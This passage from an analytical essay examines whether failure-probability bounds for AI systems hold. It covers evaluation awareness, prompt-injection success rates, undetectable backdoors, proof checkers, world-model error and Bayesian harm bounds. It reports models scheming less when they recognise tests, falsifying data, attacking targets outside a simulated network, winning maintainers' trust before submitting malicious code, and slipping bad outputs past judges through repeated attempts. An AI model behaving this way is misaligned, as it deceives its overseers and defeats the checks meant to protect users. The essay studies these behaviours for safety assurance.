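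*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) studies the difference t − u. In its example, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of tests, and a safety claim allows up to 10% in use. If other evidence indicates that test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed. The paper also proves that an average over mixed conditions can hide the difference. Over an equal mix of tests and use, a model that always keeps its contract in tests and never in use has the same average as one that keeps it half the time in both.

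### How often do models recognise tests?

Researchers call the ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness", a term that implies nothing about consciousness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 of them from tests, and asking up to five questions about each. The probability that a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real record ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

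These scores also show how far the tests are from real use. If the distance between two distributions is d, no method of telling them apart can score above 1 − (1 − d)²/2. A score of 0.89 therefore implies a distance of at least about 0.53, which is far too large to add to a safety bound. Some of this distance is unrelated to testing; Li and colleagues found, for example, that the scores depend partly on which model wrote the real records.

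Showing that a model can recognise a test when asked does not show how often it does so unprompted. One measure is how often the model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its current flagship model, describes a replay of 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, in which Astra's rate was 41.1% at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

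The rate depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which studies how models respond to hints about a user's preferences, reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The rate can also change during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which it rose from 20% to 80%.

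Models sometimes recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Vishwarupe and colleagues describe earlier work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the analysis.

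*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal signals with written output in six openly available models. In every model, a simple calculation on the internal activations could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of recognition, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs contained one. Searching the written reasoning for mentions of tests therefore gives a poor estimate of m.

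### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognising a test does not undermine a bound if the model would have acted the same way without recognising it. The best evidence that recognition sometimes matters comes from experiments that alter it directly. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of training meant to reduce scheming. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it, the training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Suppressing reasoning about being tested made covert behaviour more common, and adding such reasoning made it less common. At least part of the measured improvement therefore depended on recognition. How much of the improvement would remain in real use is unknown, because real use differs in many other ways from a test in which that reasoning is suppressed.

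Anthropic tried a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 by weakening its internal representation of being tested. According to the system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful instructions from an application's developer. Other results changed little. Anthropic suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would do the same in real use, and the original tests would be accurate.

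Other evidence points to a weaker effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks is consistent with these findings. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had mentioned a test. Test recognition that the models mentioned therefore does not explain the improvement, although recognition they did not mention still could.

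Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the network might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are simulated, the test overstates the danger. But the institute points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

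Testers cannot correct for this effect with a fixed allowance, because its size is unknown and it can go in either direction. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, for which the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper bound on the falsification rate of about 0.26% with 95% confidence. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because evaluation awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for testing.

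### Inputs found by search

Attackers are a problem even if the system behaves identically in tests and in use. Suppose an agent gives dangerous help on 1 in a million ordinary requests. An attacker who sends only requests that cause such failures makes those requests a million times more common, so the multiplicative correction for distribution shift raises the bound on the failure probability to 1.

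The rarity of such a request in ordinary traffic does not show how much effort an attacker would need to find one. At ten random attempts a second, a search would take about 28 hours on average. If each response from the agent let the attacker rule out half the remaining possibilities, 20 responses would be enough. Real searches are rarely that efficient, but once someone publishes a successful request, many others can send it.

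Developers can instead measure how often attackers succeed within a stated number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent. Using 1,810 selected attacks, it estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

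If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt and about 45% over 100 attempts. The real figure for 100 attempts could be lower, because some scenarios may resist every attack, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures. This measurement is much more relevant to security than a rate over ordinary traffic, but it depends on the distribution of attackers, and a new method of attack can quickly make it out of date.

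### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a system can have failures that no feasible search would find. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor and keeps a key to it. Anyone with the key can get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as in the last digits of the amount.

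Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can find even one application on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, like those that make digital signatures hard to forge. The bank's tests on random applications would give a correct bound on ordinary errors. If a random application triggered the backdoor with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the backdoor would add almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use, but a customer who had bought access would succeed every time.

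For two simple types of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has the complete network and its training data. Nobody has proved this for large language models. The theorem also assumes a malicious trainer, so it does not show that ordinary training creates such triggers, or how often anyone plants them. But it means that a classifier can have a failure close to every input, however long its clean test record. If the company is untrustworthy, the bank has to rely on something other than tests of the finished classifier.

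### Replies that keep a probability

One reply is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. In its replay of coding tasks, OpenAI kept the earlier part of each real session and had Astra produce the next turn, while another model simulated the responses from Astra's software tools. A judge that compared the simulated turn with the real one picked the simulated turn as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

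Better simulation reduces the distance between tests and use, but the argument still has to add an allowance for the remaining distance to the failure rate measured in tests. By the earlier formula, the judge's success implies a distance of at least about 0.08. Part of this may reflect the writing styles of the models that produced the real turns. Even so, testers would have to reduce the distance by a factor of tens of thousands to support a claim of 1 in a million. Testing on live traffic would remove the artificial signs, but any failures would then happen in real use.

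Another reply is to examine the model's internals. Researchers might find a disposition to misbehave that no test has triggered, or suppress the model's ability to recognise a test and then repeat the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

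The researchers knew the answer in that experiment because they had created the behaviour themselves. In other cases, nobody can be sure that the adjustment has removed all recognition. According to thezvi, Anthropic's adjustment of Opus 4.6 reduced what the model wrote about tests but had little effect on unwritten recognition. Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra can better control what it writes there. Any such detector, like a runtime monitor, also has a miss rate that is hard to measure.

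### Replies that remove the need for one

A proof for a component covers every input that its contract allows, so an attacker cannot break the guarantee by choosing the worst of them. The proof also holds whether or not the component recognises a test. But attackers can look for inputs that the contract does not cover.

Backdoors also limit what anyone can prove by inspecting a finished network. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no slight change to an input can fool. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method's output, a slight change to any input can fool the altered classifier, yet no efficient inspector can tell it from a sound one. No efficient procedure can then certify the sound classifiers and reject the altered ones. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider a proof that the company carried out the training correctly, including its choice of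 random numbers. Such a proof could help when the bank buys only computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the company also designs the training.

They also analyse a defence that adds random noise to every input before classifying it. The probability in this argument comes from noise the defender generates, so an attacker cannot change it by choosing unusual inputs. But the defender has to know how large the attacker's changes can be. A malicious trainer who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

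The remaining reply is to check each output before it takes effect, rather than estimate how the system tends to behave. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a guarantee of this kind can hold even if nobody understands the system that produced the output. For example, if an agent has to submit each program to a checker with a proof, the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the agent recognised a test or an attacker wrote the request. An agent that tries to cheat on every run would be useless, but it would get no more bad programs past the checker than an honest one.

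The argument then doesn't include a probability that the agent misbehaves, and depends instead on the checker, the specification and the world model. This is a large advantage where precise checks exist, as they do for many properties of software, but developers cannot yet check advice or a business plan this way.

If a learned judge replaces the proof checker, the guarantee becomes probabilistic again. Suppose the judge misses 1 bad output in 1,000, independently each time. An agent that can keep submitting bad outputs until one passes has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Stopping the agent after its first rejection keeps the chance of a bad output passing near 1 in 1,000, but only if the agent's outputs are no harder to judge than those in the judge's tests. An agent under an attacker's influence might produce the kind of output that the judge misses.

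Checking outputs one at a time can also miss a harmful plan. In the UK institute's simulated exercises, Astra sometimes made legitimate contributions to a software project to gain the maintainers' trust, so that they would later accept malicious code. Each early contribution could pass a proper check of its contents. A check on the final contribution could still prevent the harm, but only if someone had specified precisely enough what the code must not do.

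## What does a bound proved in a model say about the world?

A bound proved in a world model holds in the world only if the model allows for what actually happens. Some critics of guaranteed-safe AI think no model will be good enough for the most serious threats. Advocates reply that a model can allow for its own errors.

### The case against world models

The critics start from the fact that a proof is about symbols. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Such a proof can rule out faults in the code, but it doesn't cover a defective transistor or the physics of the landing. Car makers also verify parts of their software, but no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will never crash.

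The advocates accept this point, since their definition makes every guarantee relative to a world model. A bound proved in such a model cannot give certainty about physical events, but it can still be useful. Engineers already rely on approximate models of bridges and aircraft.

The critics next argue that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To find out whether a new DNA sequence is dangerous, one might have to predict what a virus made from it would do inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a developer can't know who will read a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it.

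The comparison with a whole body overstates the difficulty, because a model can leave out details that don't matter. An engineer can predict a car's stopping distance without simulating its atoms. But this works only when someone knows which details matter. In a new virus, one small change in the sequence might matter a great deal, and biologists often can't tell in advance which changes will. The argument is therefore much stronger for new pathogens and for persuasion than for vehicles.

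Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world, but a proof can cover a range of starting states instead of one exact state. This helps because an exact description can require a huge amount of data. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of about one millionth of a human brain, and it took up 1.4 petabytes. The proof for the braking car, by contrast, needs the gap and the speeds only to within a stated error. However, a wider range of starting states weakens the bound, and for a crowd or an economy the range of possible outcomes may soon include disaster.

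A buyer also has to know that a proof describes the machine they bought. A DNA synthesiser might have an altered chip, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proof certificates to let parties who distrust each other check that a system meets an agreed specification. The parties may need little trust to check the proof, but they need inspections or tamper-proof hardware to confirm that it applies to a particular machine.

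Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality closely enough. He likes formal verification and maintains a widely used software-testing tool, but he would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

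Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if the new problem is easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Checking a model of the world may similarly be easier than checking the AI system, and one model could serve many systems. But chess has complete, known rules, and a hospital or a software company doesn't. Engineers would also need threat modelling to decide what the model should include.

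Hatfield-Dodds adds that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools, and that a proof which treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact is irrelevant. These are serious objections to proofs about the network itself, but not to the checkers described earlier, which examine only its outputs.

### The advocates' replies

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This works for doubts that someone has thought to include. For example, an engineer who is unsure how well tyres grip in rain can give the model a range of values, but the model may still leave out ice.

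They propose modelling people with the sets of possible behaviours described earlier, which avoids predicting what anyone will do. But the set is hard to choose. If a car takes two seconds to stop, a pedestrian who may run at 3 metres per second in any direction can move 6 metres in that time. A car that had to allow for this could hardly drive past a busy pavement. If the engineers assume that pedestrians stay on the pavement, the car can drive normally, but the guarantee doesn't cover a child who runs into the road.

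The set of behaviours is even harder to choose for advice. If it includes every way a reader might use an answer, the verifier would have to block almost any useful answer, because some use of it could lead to harm. Sets of behaviours therefore work much better for physical settings than for conversation, because speed and distance limit what people can do physically.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the threat of losing control of AI implies that good models are possible. Many scenarios in which people lose control involve a system that reliably carries out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for that, they reason, people must also be able to model it accurately enough for safety.

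This inference is weak. A plan needs only one route that works, and the planner can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. A burglar can rob a house without knowing every way to rob it. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can read. The argument does show that if AIs can scheme reliably, the world isn't hopelessly unpredictable.

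Their last reply is that the objection applies to every safety strategy, since all of them rest on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is correct, and a good answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem. But some strategies assume more than others. Keeping an agent off the internet requires fewer assumptions than predicting everything it might do there. A claim of 1 in a billion also requires much more confidence in its assumptions than a claim of 1 in 100.

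### Is anything short of near-certainty useful?

Some defenders of guaranteed-safe AI object that critics attack stronger claims than its advocates make. Its definition allows a small probability of harm, and many of the proposed proofs concern narrow questions. For example, proving that a synthesiser can't make any pathogen on a fixed list doesn't require simulating a human body.

The complaint is fair for such lists, but some proponents do make the broader claim. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an agent that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative bound. That would require predictions about unfamiliar sequences. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and propose proofs that harm is impossible.

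The critics answer that weaker guarantees would be of little interest for the most serious threats. If a synthesiser made a dangerous pathogen in 1% of cases, one failure could be catastrophic, and attackers would look for it. The critics also suspect that even 50% confidence would require almost as detailed a model as near-certainty.

Whether a 1% bound is useful depends on which event it covers. If each malicious order had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 orders, so the critics are right that a rate per use gives little protection against a determined attacker. But they go too far if they mean that no bound above zero could matter. A justified 1% bound on the chance that anyone ever gets a pathogen from the machine would be valuable, especially if the chance would otherwise have been 10%.

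The claim about 50% confidence is plausible for new sequences, because any bound requires some knowledge of how they behave. It is much less plausible for the fixed list, because a partial proof might cover half the pathogens without using any biology.

### A model that is wrong with probability ε

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how to allow for model error. Suppose a specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If someone proves that the system meets the specification in the model, they should believe that it does so in the world with probability at least

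(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For this to hold, "wrong" has to mean that the world's next state is one the model had excluded. The proof covers every sequence of events the model allows, so the specification holds if the model is right at every step. Suppose that, whenever the model has been right so far, the chance of an error at the next step is at most ε. Then, as with the braking car's thousand runs, the model is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If we know only that the average error rate for each step is at most ε, we can guarantee only the union bound, 1 − nε.

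Many world models give probabilities instead of excluding states, and a forecast of a 30% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong about a single day. For these models, ε can be an upper bound on the total variation distance between the model's distribution for the next state and the true one, provided the bound holds whatever has happened before. The distance for a whole run of n steps is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ and, as with distribution shift, is added to the violation probability in the model.

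The footnote's formula can be far too pessimistic when errors persist. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong about something basic from the first step, and that otherwise it is always right. With an ε of 1%, the formula guarantees only a 37% chance of safety over 100 steps, although the true chance is at least 99%. But shortening the period of use, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, doesn't reduce the chance of this kind of error, which is 1% even if the system takes only one step.

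To measure ε, engineers could compare each new state with the states the model allowed, and count the misses. To keep the allowance for model error within 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, ε must be at most 1 in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 30 million independent steps without a miss. Showing the same 1 in 10,000 limit by testing the system directly would take 30,000 runs of 1,000 steps without a failure, which is also 30 million steps. The proof therefore saves no testing if the engineers have to measure ε on the same system.

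A bound proved in a model could save testing if the evidence for the model came from elsewhere, such as millions of ordinary car journeys, or if several systems used the same model. But ε depends on which states a system visits. A planner that uses the model to pick the best of 1,000 routes will tend to pick one on which the model is too optimistic. The model's error rate on the chosen routes could then be much higher than on ordinary journeys.

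Engineers can lower ε by making the model allow more states. A model that allows every state is never wrong, but engineers can't use it to prove anything about safety. They also need to observe the states that matter. If nobody records minor injuries, a model that wrongly excludes them will appear to have no errors.

The footnote's probability argument is correct, and it shows how quickly small errors add up. It treats every error as a violation, so the system may be safer than the formula suggests. For example, a runtime monitor may notice the first miss early enough to stop the car. But the footnote doesn't explain how to find ε, which takes most of the effort when the bound is very small.

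### When the argument may be wrong

Engineers may also be mistaken about ε or about some other premise. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for such doubts. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If an expert report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, that figure is only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound, because no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself flawed. In the paper's example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

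Suppose a developer proves a bound of 1 in a billion, and a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that its assumptions are false. If the reader knows nothing about the risk when the assumptions fail, P(X | not A) could be as high as 1. The total risk could then be just over 1%, so the proof doesn't give this reader a bound below 1%. The table shows how the upper limit changes if the reader can also bound P(X | not A).

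| Doubt about the assumptions | No limit on the risk if they fail | Risk at most 1 in 100 if they fail | Risk at most 1 in 10,000 if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

Tightening the proved bound to 1 in 10 billion would barely change any of these figures. To keep the total near 1 in a billion with 1% doubt about the assumptions, the developer would have to show that the risk if they fail is at most about 1 in 10 million. The same doubt has a proportionally smaller effect on weaker bounds, raising a bound of 10% to at most about 11%.

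Ord and colleagues use retractions of biomedical papers to gauge how large the doubt is likely to be. About 6 in 100,000 papers were retracted, but correcting for weaker scrutiny at less prominent journals raises the estimate to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws may be higher still. These figures come from a different field and are weak evidence about any particular safety argument, but they make a doubt of 1 in a billion hard to believe.

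An argument with more steps has more places for errors. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the yearly risk of a disaster below 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps, and an error probability of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give it about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but no one would be alive to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous.

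Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the background theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculations. Computer-checked proofs mainly address errors in the calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. A proof checker would have accepted a correct calculation from that incomplete model.

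One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the risk estimate. Ord and colleagues answer that when the estimate is already extremely low, almost any plausible estimate of the risk if the argument fails is higher. Another objection is that using the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can be completely sure that dropping a pencil won't cause a disaster. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the risks cancel. This answer doesn't help a developer of a powerful agent, because such an agent could plausibly cause serious harm.

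They also apply the argument to their own method. Even if there were a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the reported estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that it is right would raise the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They then argued that any that failed to evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, and that cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from charged black holes. Finally, they argued that even stable, neutral black holes would grow too slowly to matter, citing the survival of old stars as evidence. As with monitors, the benefit depends on independence, because two safety arguments that rely on the same world model may fail together.

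### Bounds across many theories

A verifier can consider many models and take the most pessimistic of those that fit the data, instead of trusting one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds of this kind. Each candidate model, or theory, gives probabilities for observations and for harm. Every theory starts with a prior probability, which the verifier updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive to get the theory's posterior probability.

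Their first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes a countable list of theories that all make different predictions, with the true theory on the list and given a prior above zero. For any proposed action, the verifier finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is at most the one this theory predicts. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so its users can't know when the bound begins to hold.

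The second theorem drops the assumption of independent draws and needs no waiting period. The verifier ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. Let w be the true theory's prior. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every proposed action:

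true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The proof works because data from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, that theory's posterior never falls below δ × w. This is more than α, and the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the verifier always keeps the true theory. Since the bound is the maximum over a set that includes it, the bound can't be too low.

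Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the developer wants 95% confidence. Then α must be below 5 in 100,000. If the verifier keeps a theory with a posterior of only 1 in 10,000, and this theory gives an action a 50% chance of causing harm, the bound for the action is at least 50%. The same theory would add only 0.005 percentage points to an estimate averaged over all theories. The method is therefore very conservative, and it becomes more so as the required confidence rises.

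δ is also the kind of doubt that Ord and colleagues describe. A developer who wants an action's total probability of harm to be near 1 in a million also needs a δ of about 1 in a million. With the same prior, α must then be below 1 in a billion, so the verifier may have to reject an action because of a theory to which it assigns almost no probability.

More data can rule out a false theory only if the theory predicts something different from what happens. Two theories may both fit everything observed so far but make different predictions about an action nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since simple theories that fit any amount of data might still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

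The theorem's main condition is that the true theory is among those considered. If it isn't, the posterior may settle on the theories closest to the truth, which could fit ordinary events very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. Considering many models therefore helps when we are unsure which one is right, but not when all of them omit a danger.

The records of harm can also mislead the verifier. One theory might define harm as what actually happens, and another as what the system records. Their predictions agree until the recording fails, after which the recorded data fit the second better. With a small enough α, the verifier very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the verifier can block the first attempt.

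Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simple game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. An agent tried to earn rewards, but a reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game, so profitable actions were often dangerous. The 1,024 candidate rules for the rewards were equally likely at first and always included the true rule.

With α near 0, the verifier rejected almost every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler method that averages the risk over all theories. The true rule's prior was 1 in 1,024, so the theorem's guarantee applies only when α is below that, where the verifier is very cautious. Even in this small game, where the main condition held by design, it was hard to get both the guarantee and useful behaviour.

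In realistic settings, no computer can calculate the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate it with a neural network. The theorem does not cover the network's errors, which would need a separate bound, or the possibility that an agent learns to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Can the estimator be trusted?

Bengio's later work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, concerns whether training could produce a predictor with aims of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes training a system to estimate the probability of events without ever rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. The system also learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain human writing without adopting the writers' goals.

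According to LawZero, the central result is that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system of this kind. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, which the training does not encourage. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) adds that the constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception.

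In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. A small share doesn't imply a small probability, because training doesn't choose predictors at random. Good language models are also a tiny share of all possible networks, yet training finds them. The argument therefore depends on showing that training doesn't favour predictors with goals.

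If the conditions hold for a real training process, the result would reduce the important doubt that a verifier built on such a predictor might deliberately understate risks. It would not show that the predictor's list of theories includes the true one, or that its honest estimates are accurate to 1 in a million. Bengio limits the guarantees to misalignment and agency that arise within the predictor, and notes that the predictor could still be part of an agent. Hatfield-Dodds points out that turning a tool that recommends actions into an agent takes little more than a loop that carries them out. The agent's actions would need a separate safety argument.

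## How do safety cases use failure probabilities?

For decades, regulators in aviation and nuclear power have set numerical limits on failure. Engineers can show by calculation that hardware meets such a limit, but for software they rely mostly on a demanding development process. Developers of frontier AI have only recently begun to write safety cases, and they state their main conclusions in words.

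### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Redundant hardware can meet aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. If two flight computers fail independently, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

If both computers run the same program, however, one mistake in it could stop both, and the calculation doesn't account for that. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, addresses such mistakes by requiring more thorough development and checking for programs whose failure would be more serious. Each program has a level, from E for the least serious failures to A for the most serious. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's warning that a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The standard also gives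 no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

The figure of 1 in 10 billion therefore covers only the risk from hardware if the software is sound. It does not include any doubt about the software.

Engineers chose this arrangement because nobody can test for 3 billion hours before certification. In Littlewood and Strigini's unkind summary of the earlier standard, DO-178B, a very low failure probability is required, nobody can prove that a system achieves it, and so certifiers adopt another, insufficient method. Some readers called this a caricature. Others used the same facts to defend the standard, arguing that it makes little sense to demand a demonstration nobody can give. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must think it leads to fewer accidents, which is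 a claim about probabilities.

They add that reviews and proofs are evidence of perfection, not of a small failure rate, so even the most rigorous ones leave doubt that cannot be converted into a rate of 1 failure in a billion hours.

Daniels and Tudor report that, at a meeting one of them attended, the European aviation regulator EASA refused to accept rigour as the only protection against a shared fault that disables all flight controls. EASA promotes the use of programs written by separate teams, although it requires only independence, and its American counterpart took a different view. Neither program would have a failure rate, so a safety case could not multiply the two rates to put a number on the extra protection.

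### Testing under IEC 61508

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, is more quantitative. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates. An annex gives how much failure-free operation would qualify existing software for each level. The table shows the annex's figures for 95% confidence, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
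|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

These figures come from applying the 3/n rule to the strict end of each range. A system that only needs to stay below the upper end needs a tenth as much evidence. The annex is advisory.

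Whether testing can demonstrate SIL 4 depends on whether the system acts on demand or runs continuously. A reactor's shutdown system acts only on demand, so 300,000 simulated demands would be enough, which would take five weeks at ten seconds each. Software that runs continuously would need 3 billion hours of testing. The standard still highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, although another part of it states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

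Most users of IEC 61508 therefore follow its list of recommended practices, which gets stricter with each level. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that these users still had not agreed on how much reliability the practices achieve. Nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Such figures would help a reader judge how much to doubt a proof like the one for the braking filter.

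Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for software more generally. A program could count its own executions and give a wrong output when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. After 65,535 clean runs, the 3/n rule gives a bound of about 1 in 22,000 on the failure rate, but the next run is certain to fail.

The example is correct, but its runs are not independent draws from the conditions of use, as the rule requires. If testers set the counter to a random value before each run, the program would fail on 1 run in 65,536 and the bound would be true, but they would have to know that the counter matters. Daniels and Tudor add that a million copies running for an hour each provide different evidence from one copy running for a million hours. The warning applies to anyone who tests an AI agent on thousands of short tasks and then lets it work for days.

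### Confidence in an argument

A safety case contains many claims besides failure rates, and someone has to decide how much to trust the case as a whole. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a method for this that separates the number inside a claim, such as a reliability of 99.9%, from the confidence that the claim is true.

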